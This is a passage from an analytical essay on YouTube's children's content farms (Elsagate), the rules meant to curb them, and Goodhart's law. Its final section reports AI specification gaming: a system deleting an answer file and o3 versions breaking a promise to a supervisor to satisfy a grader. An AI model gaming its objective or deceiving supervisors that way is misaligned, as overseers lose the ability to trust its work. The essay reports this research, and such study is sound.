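The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, one of the dissenters, wanted a "technological backstop" to make sure targeted advertising to children stopped, according to EPIC's *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019). YouTube said it would use AI to find children's videos that creators had not labelled. It also promised $100 million over three years to encourage more videos for children, PBS reported.

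Since 1 January 2020, creators worldwide have had to label videos aimed at children "made for kids". YouTube shows no personalized adverts on labelled videos, even to adults, and turns off features such as comments, notifications to subscribers and saving to playlists. A child who watches an unlabelled video may still get personalized adverts.

Advertisers pay less when they cannot choose viewers by their past behaviour. Some channels that switched off personalized adverts before the deadline lost 60% to 90% of their advertising income. Every labelled video therefore earned less per view, whatever its quality. This also gave producers a reason to leave the label off, although the FTC warned that it could fine them up to $42,530 per video.

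The European Union's Digital Services Act also bans personalized advertising aimed at children under 18. Like the settlement, this ban restricts how companies make money from a child's attention but does not govern which videos a recommender chooses.

### What happened to children's channels

*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of the settlement on 5,066 American channels, using data on 1.8 million videos. The sample consisted of education, entertainment, and film and animation channels from the 100,000 with the most subscribers worldwide. Before the settlement, 697 of the channels had made only children's videos, 597 had made some, and 3,772 had made none.

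The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups change over the same period. Their comparison group was channels that made no children's videos. Suppose children's channels went from 10 videos a month to 9, while the others went from 10 to 11. This method relies on the assumption that the children's channels would also have reached 11 without the settlement, so the estimated effect is a drop of 2 videos out of 11, or 18%.

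The actual comparison ran from July 2018 to December 2020. It adjusted for lasting differences between channels and for changes that affected all of them in the same week. It also treated the last four months of 2019 separately, because producers may have reacted to the announcement before the rules changed. The final version of *COPPAcalypse?*, in the journal *Management Science*, gives these effects on channels that had made only children's videos:

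| Measure | Change relative to other channels |
|---|---|
| Videos posted | −18% |
| Share of content that was original | −9% |
| Share of videos with captions written by a person | −28% |
| Viewer ratings | −9% |
| Views | −20% |

The researchers measured originality by checking a video's transcript for passages the same channel had used before, as happens when a producer joins old episodes into a compilation. Children's channels already reused material far more than other channels did. The number of videos fell by 18% and the original share by 9%, so the amount of original material fell by about 25% (1 − 0.82 × 0.91).

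In 2020, 17.5% of the channels that had made only children's videos posted nothing, compared with about 5% of the other channels. Of the channels that had made both children's and other videos, 36% stopped making children's videos. Smaller channels cut their output most, while the largest quarter of channels had no significant loss of views.

A fall in advertising rates can hurt careful producers more than content farms. One children's creator gave Johnson and colleagues figures showing a 73% drop in advertising prices. If a video with 300,000 views had earned $300 before the drop, it would now earn $81. A video that cost $200 to make would go from a $100 profit to a $119 loss, while one that cost $1 would still make an $80 profit. Producers can also respond by cutting costs, for example by reusing episodes or using automatic captions.

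However, the study does not show that good videos declined more than bad ones. The researchers did not rate what the videos taught or whether they were disturbing. Their sample contained only successful American channels, while many of the known content farms were foreign, small or both. Their originality measure also excluded the 5% of channels that uploaded the most and required English transcripts, so it would have left out a wordless superhero skit.

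The figures for views are less reliable than those for output, because the data on views began only in October 2019, after the announcement. The pandemic, which began a few months into 2020, may also have affected children's channels differently from others. Advertisers may have moved their money to the comparison channels, which would exaggerate the effect. The researchers found no sudden rise in those channels' output, and they also compared children's channels with their own output a year earlier. A separate study of 1,676 educational channels in several English-speaking countries found a similar fall in supply.

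It is also hard to tell which part of the settlement caused the decline, because advertising and other features changed on the same day. According to the working paper, YouTube rebuilt search and recommendations for children's videos to stop using personal data. The abstract of the final version says only that YouTube "limited personalization", and gives adverts, notifications and playlists as examples. If recommendations did stop using personal data, a toddler's viewing history would have affected them less after 2020 than the engineers' papers suggest.

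### Paying for quality

The settlement reduced the income of every children's video, but YouTube's next rules distinguished high-quality videos from low-quality ones. On 12 July 2021 YouTube published its quality principles for children's content. Hunter wrote that software would automatically mark videos as high or low quality, which alarmed creators because the low-quality principles mentioned toys. At first the principles affected recommendations and admission to the YouTube Kids app. In November 2021 YouTube also began using them to decide who could earn money.

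A channel that focuses heavily on low-quality children's videos can lose its place in the Partner Program, and a single low-quality video can lose some or all of its advertising. YouTube's *Best practices for kids & family content* lists six kinds of low quality, which cover most of what content farms did, as the table shows. The examples in the table are illustrative and don't represent decisions by YouTube.

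| Low-quality principle | A video it would seem to cover |
|---|---|
| Heavily promotional | Unwrapping one toy after another |
| Encouraging negative behaviour | AI-generated children riding without seatbelts |
| Deceptively educational | A lesson on vowels that shows consonants |
| Hard to follow | "Wrong Heads" |
| Sensational or misleading | A title stuffed with popular keywords |
| Strange use of children's characters | Peppa Pig tortured by a dentist |

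The principles affect both recommendations and advertising, so they can reduce a bad video's views as well as its income per view. They also reward good videos with more recommendations. In theory, this approach is better targeted than the settlement, which cut the income of careful producers and content farms alike.

YouTube's only evidence that the principles worked is a figure in a guide for creators, which reports that viewing of high-quality content in the YouTube Kids app rose by more than 45% between 2021 and September 2023. The company decided what counted as high quality and gave no figure for low-quality videos or for total viewing. If total viewing in the app grew at the same rate, the share that went to high-quality videos would not have changed. The figure also does not cover the main site, where content farms had most of their documented success.

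The guide also describes how Ryan's World, a very popular channel that began with toy reviews, moved towards science experiments and other learning activities. Its producer partly credited the principles for the change. This is a plausible example of a large producer changing its videos to earn more, though the account comes from YouTube's own publicity.

Enforcement has been patchy. The rules were more than four years old when YouTube suspended the five AI channels that The New York Times had asked about. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar channels it had already caught. Formally, the principles also apply only to videos "made for kids", so a producer who leaves the label off may escape both the principles and the limits on advertising.

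### Rules against mass production

YouTube can also use its general rules to stop paying content farms, whether or not their videos are for children. On 15 July 2025 it renamed its rule against "repetitious content" as a rule against "inauthentic content" and made clear that it covered mass-produced videos. YouTube called this "a minor update" and said that such videos had never been allowed to earn money. The rule applies to whole channels, so a producer who posts one set of near-identical videos can lose the income from everything else on the channel.

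YouTube has published no figures on how the rule affected output. The rule did not stop mass production, since JoJoFunland, which went on to post 46 videos a day, opened three weeks later. But that channel may never have earned anything.

In July 2026 YouTube replaced the inauthentic-content rule with three categories: generic or repetitive content, "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, and AI characters posing as experts on subjects such as health. YouTube presented the change as a clarification of existing rules, according to Southern's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (2026) and Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). Some reports, however, described it as a crackdown.

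The wording did change, though. In June a channel complied with this rule if an average viewer could clearly tell its videos apart, but by August YouTube also required each video to "deliver creative, educational, or other value". A channel with thousands of different but worthless alphabet songs might have complied in June, but should fail the added requirement. The examples of off-putting content include unrelated AI clips joined together to shock viewers, and repeated scenes of animals in danger.

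Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, explained the rules in an interview that Engadget reported in August. He said YouTube was "agnostic" about the tools creators use. Engadget's *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* described the three types of content as banned, but the rules only stop channels from earning money.

YouTube's advertising rules also seem to cover the AI cartoons of mutilated kittens. Since March 2026, videos that combine gore with young-looking characters in distress, "whether human or non-human", have been unable to earn advertising income, according to YouTube's log of policy changes.

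On 11 August YouTube (2026) announced new audience thresholds for earning money, which can be applied without anyone judging a video. To share advertising income, new channels will need 1,000 subscribers and either 8,000 hours of viewing in a year or 20 million views of Shorts in 90 days. From February 2027, channels already in the Partner Program will earn money from Shorts only if their Shorts have had 10 million views in the previous 90 days. In 2017 a channel needed 10,000 views to carry adverts.

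For Shorts, this makes it less profitable to spread videos over many channels. A producer who gets 50 million views in 90 days will still be paid if they are all on one channel, but will earn nothing if they are split evenly across ten. JoJoFunland, with 3.1 million views in five and a half months, would be far below the threshold. But if its videos were too long to count as Shorts, it would reach the 8,000 hours with an average of about nine seconds watched per view. The thresholds also exclude small creators who make good videos, and don't affect the most successful slop channels.

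In December YouTube went further and moved to demonetize AI-generated music. Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, described the change as a plan, and a day later Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, reported it as YouTube's policy. If the change extends to nursery rhymes, it could take away the income of many AI children's channels, because songs are among their main products.

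### Asking viewers about slop

On 17 March 2026 YouTube began asking some viewers to rate how much a video "feels like AI slop", from "not at all" to "extremely", according to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop* (2026). If YouTube uses the ratings in its ranking, videos that people watch but do not value could get fewer views. The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* (2026) reported that some users suspected Google wanted free training data for its own AI.

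Like YouTube's other surveys, this one works poorly for toddlers. A two-year-old cannot understand the question but may tap an answer to make the box go away. A parent who answers may have seen only a few seconds of the video.

Random taps bring the average ratings of good and bad videos closer together. Suppose parents give every slop video a 5 and every good video a 1, while toddlers tap at random and so average 3. If toddlers give 60% of the answers, the slop averages 3.8 and the good videos 2.2. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 1.6, and a rule that acted on averages above 4 would miss all the slop. Real toddlers might do worse than random if they always tap the same spot.

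Even a careful adult's answer to the survey doesn't measure whether a video benefits a child. A useful counting song with AI pictures may feel like AI slop, while a frightening hand-drawn cartoon is not AI slop. In *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, Constantin (2026) reported doubts about the survey's accuracy and complaints that YouTube's wider campaign was hurting people who make their own videos but never appear in them.

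YouTube could run a better survey by asking parents, away from the video, whether they want their child to see it again. It could show them a random minute instead of the opening, which producers can polish. Parents can at least understand the question, though they are not experts on child development and those who answer may be unusually attentive.

### A hand-picked catalogue

YouTube could instead have people choose every video that small children see. A producer would then earn nothing from the app by uploading hundreds of versions of a song, because a person would have to approve each one before any child saw it. In July 2019 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised investors "more curated content" in YouTube Kids. YouTube says it had drastically reduced the number of channels in the app by 2021. Parents can already limit a child to videos they have approved, but they have to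 choose those videos themselves.

The work would be smaller than YouTube's total uploads suggest. In January 2020 about 170,000 channels made only children's videos. The American children's channels that Johnson and colleagues studied posted an average of 1.7 videos a week. If all 170,000 channels posted at that rate and each video lasted ten minutes, about 1,200 people working 40 hours a week could have watched every new video once. This estimate is probably too high for 2020, since small channels tend to post less. But a thousand channels as productive as JoJoFunland would more than double the number of videos.

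But a catalogue does not have to consider every upload. YouTube is available in 80 languages, and 40 people could watch 1,000 hours of video in each, or 80,000 hours in total, in a year. A child who watched an hour a day would need almost three years to get through 1,000 hours, even without the repetition that toddlers enjoy. These figures leave out the work of finding good videos, replacing old ones and settling disagreements, but staff time does not seem to be the main obstacle.

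The larger drawback would be less choice. An unknown animator would need a reviewer's approval instead of an audience, and reviewers would probably favour familiar companies. A thousand hours might serve a child who likes popular songs, but not one fascinated by excavators or one who wants stories in a regional dialect. Reviewers would also have to decide what counts as good. When Kirkorian opened YouTube Kids in 2019, she found "Baby Shark" and *Lucas the Spider*, which she called wholesome but not educational.

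A catalogue would protect only the children who use it. In a 2019 American survey, 7% of children aged 8 to 12 said they used YouTube Kids more than the main site. Younger children use the app more than older ones do, but in the later American study, most two-year-olds who regularly watched YouTube did so on the main site. To protect them, YouTube would have to recognize when a toddler is watching on a parent's account, or parents would have to open YouTube Kids for them.

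## What kind of failure this was

If the problem with YouTube's children's videos was poor moderation, better filters should fix it. If the problem was what the recommender rewarded, producers will keep making videos that score well and get past the filters. And if the problem was that YouTube earned too much from the views, it may have little reason to improve the filters or change the recommender.

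### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. People now usually shorten Goodhart's law to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Watch time fits this well. Longer viewing may be a fair sign of a better video until producers' incomes depend on it and they start joining songs into hour-long compilations.

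*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its connection to the goal. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Variant | How the connection breaks | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors | A video scores well because it played on after children had left the room |
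| Extremal | The connection holds in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones | Long viewing is a good sign in adults but not in toddlers who rarely stop |
| Causal | The person in charge changes the proxy without changing the goal | YouTube adds autoplay, and minutes rise although the videos are no better |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | A producer stuffs a title with popular keywords |

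Only the adversarial variant requires producers to adapt. If YouTube had stopped accepting children's videos in 2013, its recommender could still have favoured the longest compilations in the existing library, but nobody would have made thousands more in response.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial variant further. Sometimes an outsider already has a conflicting goal and exploits how the system selects. In what they call Cobra effects, the people in charge create the problem by rewarding the proxy. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes.

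Content farms are an example of the cobra effect, since YouTube paid them for views. Someone who uploaded a violent Peppa Pig parody to upset people had a goal that conflicted with YouTube's from the start. Removing advertising income should discourage the farms but do little to stop the parodist.

A proxy can also fail more or less badly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. The paper proves that which version applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. The evidence about harm to children supports the weak version for most content-farm videos, which offered little beyond amusement. The strong version fits the far smaller number of frightening videos.

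### When people know how they are scored

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification, in which people change what a program sees to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that pupils do better if their parents own many books. If the school uses this to choose pupils, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The paper calls this gaming, and its definition covers methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give an unintended advantage. Hour-long compilations fit that definition, whereas buying views would be cheating.

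"Strategic Classification" describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant can then change their own details at a cost. Jury wants to judge the original details correctly. Contestant gets 1 for being accepted and −1 for being rejected, so if they would otherwise be rejected, any change that gets them accepted is worth making if it costs less than 2.

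A jury can allow for this in advance. Suppose the school wants families who own at least 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 60 books to any family. If the school asks for 100, a family with 40 can buy its way in. If it asks for 160, only families who started with at least 100 will find it worthwhile, although those with fewer than 160 now have to buy books too. If books are free, every family can reach any number, and the school learns nothing from the count.

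Generative AI has brought children's videos closer to this last case, because producers can now disguise a video at almost no cost.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the researchers were partly wrong about how much spammers lose by changing a review. But many spammers do lose something by changing a message. If they remove a link to harmful software, for example, the message no longer serves its purpose. A content farm loses much less by replacing Elsa with a kitten in its videos.

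For some cost functions, computing a nearly ideal rule is intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that only have to be better than similar rules. These are worst-case results, so they don't mean that YouTube cannot improve its filters.

Strategic classification describes the YouTube Kids filter better than the recommender, because the filter accepts or rejects videos while the recommender ranks them against each other. Hardt and colleagues note that keeping a rule secret is not a reliable defence, since outsiders can often learn it from the results. This applies to both systems, and producers learned the rules by watching view counts.

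### Who was gaming what?

Three failures can look alike from the outside: an AI system can game its own objective, outsiders can game that objective, or the objective can serve the system's owner but not its users.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) cites several examples of systems that gamed their own objectives without needing any outside interference. One system was supposed to move an object on a table but moved the table instead. Another deleted the file that contained the correct answers.

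YouTube's engineers describe a recommender that predicted how long people would watch and ranked videos accordingly. It did not tamper with the count of minutes watched. It may well have learned that toddlers sit through almost anything, but it showed them content-farm videos as a direct result of the task it had been given.

Much of what producers did, such as stuffing titles with keywords, was a case of outsiders gaming the recommendation system's objective. Manheim calls it "accidental steering" when several parties together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not expect. Imitation among producers fits this description, because each could copy the same popular song without intending to fill YouTube with thousands of versions.

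If a ranking objective serves only its owner, producers don't need to game it to profit. If a toddler watches a dull compilation for an hour with adverts throughout, YouTube and the producer both earn money, and the ranking has done what a business might want.

Manheim's definition of a multi-party failure helps separate this from gaming. The definition requires no malice, but the failing party must end up worse off by its own standards because of what others did. YouTube became worse off when advertisers paused their spending in November 2017. Before that, the same videos may have been a success for the company and a failure only for the children who watched them.

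### Why it matters that viewers can leave

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how creators respond when a platform ranks by engagement. Creators can put both quality and tricks, such as a misleading thumbnail, into a video. Quality increases engagement and benefits the viewer. Tricks also increase engagement, with less effort, but they reduce the benefit to the viewer.

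Each creator makes one video. The platform then picks the video with the most engagement from those that are worth the viewer's time. The viewer watches only if the benefit is not negative, and the model assumes that viewers can judge this without error. The simplest version is

engagement = Q + T

benefit = Q − T/t + α

cost = Q + γT

Here Q is quality, T is tricks, t is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of a video with neither. A unit of quality costs 1, and a unit of tricks costs γ, which is less than 1. A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends the video.

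If t = 1 and α = 0, viewers leave any video with more tricks than quality, so a creator who adds tricks has to add as much quality to keep them. Quality and tricks therefore rise together. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users and found that angrier tweets got slightly more likes. The correlation was 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. This is weak support, since anger and likes are rough measures of tricks and quality.

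In the model's most surprising result, making tricks cheaper can improve the average quality of what people watch, because creators spend less on tricks and more on the quality needed to offset them. In the example, a creator with a budget of 1 can afford up to 1/(1 + γ) units each of tricks and quality.

This depends on viewers leaving. If they always stay, creators have no reason to pay for quality, because tricks bring more engagement for the same money. The last column of the table extends the model to viewers who always stay, and is not from the paper.

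| Cost of one unit of tricks | Most quality if viewers can leave | Most tricks if viewers always stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 |

When tricks cost a fifth as much, viewers who can leave get better videos, while those who always stay get videos with five times as many tricks and no quality.

In the model, viewers with a high tolerance for tricks stay because tricks bother them less, so staying still shows that the video was worth their time. Toddlers are different because they may stay even if the video harms them as much as it would harm someone who left.

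Even adults may do badly in this model. If tricks are free and viewers are alike, creators add tricks until viewers get no benefit from watching. Viewers would then be better off with random recommendations, provided a video made without any effort has some value to them (α > 0). When viewers differ, random recommendations can leave them better or worse off.

### Two videos and a toddler

A made-up example with two videos, again not from the paper, shows how this affects a ranking. Benefit is now simply quality minus tricks.

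| | Video X | Video Y |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6 | 1 |
| Tricks | 1 | 7 |
| Engagement if the viewer stays | 7 | 8 |
| Benefit | 5 | −6 |

An adult leaves Y immediately, so Y gets no engagement and X ranks first. But a toddler stays, so Y ranks first by 8 to 7, although X would be much better for the child.

If YouTube used a single ranking for everyone, adults' lack of engagement with Y would help protect toddlers from it. Y's average engagement would be 8 times the share of toddlers in the audience, so Y would beat X only if more than 87.5% of viewers were toddlers. But YouTube ranks videos separately for each account, and adults' reactions to Y may count for little on an account that mostly plays nursery rhymes.

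Parents could provide some of the missing protection. If they stopped Y at the start more than one time in eight, its average engagement would fall below 7. If they noticed only halfway through, they would have to stop it more than one time in four. This works only if parents stop Y more often than X, so taking the tablet away at dinner time doesn't help, because it affects both videos equally.

The engagement scores in the example are also close. If Y had 13 units of tricks instead of 7, its engagement would be 14, and parents would have to stop it at the start more than half the time for it to lose.

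### Models with generative AI

*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing the toddler's situation, because being selective takes viewers effort. Viewers either look for good videos or watch whatever comes up. Producers either put in effort or don't, and earn the same amount per view either way. Over time, both groups switch to whatever has been working better.

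Suppose there are 20 videos, viewers have time for 10, and a good video is worth 1 more to them than a bad one. Being selective pays most when exactly 10 videos are good. A selective viewer then sees all 10, and an unselective one sees about 5, so the most that a viewer can gain is 5. If the effort costs more than that, viewers stop choosing and producers stop making good videos. In general, quality collapses if

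m × σ × (1 − σ) × (benefit of a good video − benefit of a bad one) < cost of choosing

where m is the number of videos and σ is the share that a viewer has time for.

This condition does not include what producers earn per view, so paying more for every view cannot prevent the collapse. Choosing well is practically impossible for a two-year-old. A parent can choose instead, and good labels or lists of approved videos would make that easier. The model does not cover paying more for good videos than for bad ones, as YouTube has tried to do since 2021, so it does not show that this would fail.

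Low-effort videos already cost nothing in this model. Generative AI would therefore make matters worse mainly by making bad videos harder to recognize.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models how AI changes the kinds of videos people make. Creators can pay to make a video that suits their own taste, or use a free AI generator whose output follows a fixed mix. Suppose viewers are evenly split between two kinds of song, but 90% of the AI's songs are of one kind. If every creator used the AI, one version of the paper's formula gives 11% fewer likes than if the mix of songs matched viewers' tastes (√(0.5 × 0.9) + √(0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89).

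The platform also loses income, so it has its own reason to act. Chaimanowong shows that it can do better by sharing some revenue with certain creators, without having to detect AI. But this approach relies on viewers' likes to identify which videos are scarce, and toddlers who watch either kind of song would not provide that information.

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) accounts for the growing burden on every viewer as AI content makes good content harder to find. If this burden is small, more AI content makes people better off overall. If it is large, they gain at first and then lose as AI content increases. For children's videos, much of this burden would fall on parents searching for something good.

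### Other explanations for the episode

One alternative is that YouTube failed to enforce its rules. A recommender cannot promote deleted videos, and the purge of November 2017 showed that YouTube could delete a great many at once. Yet the disturbing videos that Papadamou and colleagues found had been online for about two and a half years on average, excluding those YouTube had already removed.

Bridle complained that newspapers that treated the affair as a moderation problem missed the mechanisms behind it. That seems right for the mass-produced songs, many of which broke no rules. But poor moderation explains a good deal in the case of counterfeit cartoons with torture scenes, whatever led people to make them.

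Others see the failure as a business choice. Google earned money from the same adverts as the producers, the largest removals came after advertisers paused their spending, and the 2019 ranking change showed that YouTube could redirect traffic within days. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) formalises this argument. In its model, a platform earns money from good and bad content alike and pays for moderation, so any moderation reduces its profit when the supply of content is fixed. But the profit formula takes advertising income per unit of content as given, so it leaves out advertisers who stop spending.

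However, Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality once creators have adapted, so YouTube's ranking might have been a mistake even as a way of making money. But their proof requires viewers who differ in their tolerance for tricks. If viewers are all alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. Viewers in the model can also leave. The business explanation is therefore more convincing for toddlers than for adults, because a toddler who stays keeps earning money for the platform.

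Another possibility is that children wanted these videos. Bridle had seen young relatives happily watching nursery rhymes on YouTube and described children as captivated by surprise eggs. Perhaps the recommender correctly detected what children liked, and producers supplied it. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) calls for research into what people use AI slop for, which is a better starting point than assuming it has no use.

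We cannot tell from view counts how much of this demand was real. Wei and colleagues studied channels that star children and compared videos within each channel. Videos with exaggerated emotions in the title or thumbnail had about 66% more views than the others, and those in which children performed scripted or planned activities had 56% more. Product placement brought no clear advantage. Because the videos compared came from the same channel, the channel's popularity cannot explain these differences. But viewers may have preferred the emotional videos, or YouTube may have recommended them more, and either could have produced the higher view counts. Even if the demand was real, it would not show that the videos were good for children.

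The remaining possibility is that this was a moral panic. Papadamou and colleagues' classifier flagged as disturbing only 1.1% of the 233,337 videos in their Elsagate collection and 0.5% of the 154,957 in their collection of other children's videos. The most popular skits were fairly mild, violence was rare in the viewing histories of real toddlers, and no experiment has measured harm from such videos. The classifier missed many disturbing videos, so the true shares are probably higher, but children did not normally see horror on YouTube.

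On a site as large as YouTube, even very rare videos can frighten thousands of children and produce many news stories. If children watched a billion videos a week and 1 in 100,000 was horrifying, that would still be 10,000 horrifying views every week. So the growing number of news stories and worried parents didn't disprove YouTube's claim that such videos were extremely rare, although Bridle thought they had "utterly refuted" it.

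Several of these explanations can be true at once. The table lists evidence that would help to tell how much each one contributed.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Producers gamed the recommender | Producers change their videos soon after a ranking change, although the rules and children's searches stay the same |
| YouTube moderated badly | Faster removal gets rid of most of the videos, and few new ones replace them |
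| YouTube made a business choice | Internal records show that it rejected an effective remedy because of lost viewing or income |
| Children wanted the videos | Children choose them just as often in an app without recommendations or autoplay |
| The affair was a moral panic | YouTube's records from before the purge show that disturbing videos took up a negligible share of small children's viewing |

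There is already some evidence that creators gamed YouTube's recommendations. The reply girls of 2012 depended on one feature of the recommender, and the makers of Toy Monster switched to superheroes after seeing how well other channels were doing. These examples help explain why people made certain videos, but they explain little about why YouTube left so many online. Moderation and business motives matter most there.

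### What applies to other AI systems

Any AI system that chooses among things other people supply can have a similar problem, especially if those people earn money when their work is chosen. One example is AI programs that answer questions using websites. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) describes publishers that rewrite their documents so that an AI system will cite them. Each publisher gains from being cited but loses something by moving away from what it originally wanted to write, which limits how much it will change. A content farm has no original message to protect, so it has no similar limit.

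Like toddlers, adults who use such a program may not be able to judge what it gives them. A person who asks a medical question may not recognize a bad answer, and so may keep using the program. Here too, continued use would be weak evidence that the program helps them.

The comparison does not extend to every AI system. A program that reads X-rays in a hospital usually has no suppliers who earn more when it picks their images. It can fail in other ways, but YouTube's experience with producers offers little guidance on those.

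Elsagate is also poor evidence that AI systems learn to cheat on their own. Researchers study that question separately. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used the term "adversarial Goodhart" for a model that manipulates the proxy used to train it, and judged the models in its experiments too weak to do this.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied a related behaviour in more capable models. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards outputs for scoring well with an automated grader. They wanted to know how far a model's behaviour depended on what the grader rewarded, even when the model's developers wanted something else.

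They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
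|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version depended much more on the grader's supposed preferences. These versions had no safety training, and the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

In this experiment the model itself did the optimizing, whereas on YouTube a market of producers did it by trying out videos and copying the ones that got views. A producer could succeed this way without knowing anything about the recommender. Højmark and colleagues would not count the equivalent in a model as reward-seeking, because their definition requires the model to act on some representation of the grader. By this standard, a studio that copied a popular Finger Family song would not qualify, but a producer YouTube had coached on engagement might.

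Their method could also be used to study producers. A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves like one that tries to satisfy the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Similarly, a dedicated teacher and a content farm may both upload alphabet songs while those are popular. They would differ once the ranking began to favour something else, because the content farm would follow the ranking.

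The remedies differ, though. OpenAI can retrain a model or stop using it, and o3's written reasoning often showed why it broke the promise. YouTube cannot retrain producers or read their reasoning, and when it closes one channel, others can copy whatever made it successful.

Both companies have trouble detecting the problem from good scores alone. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will keep scoring well. Similarly, a producer who learns which videos parents give five stars could do well in YouTube's surveys without teaching a child anything.
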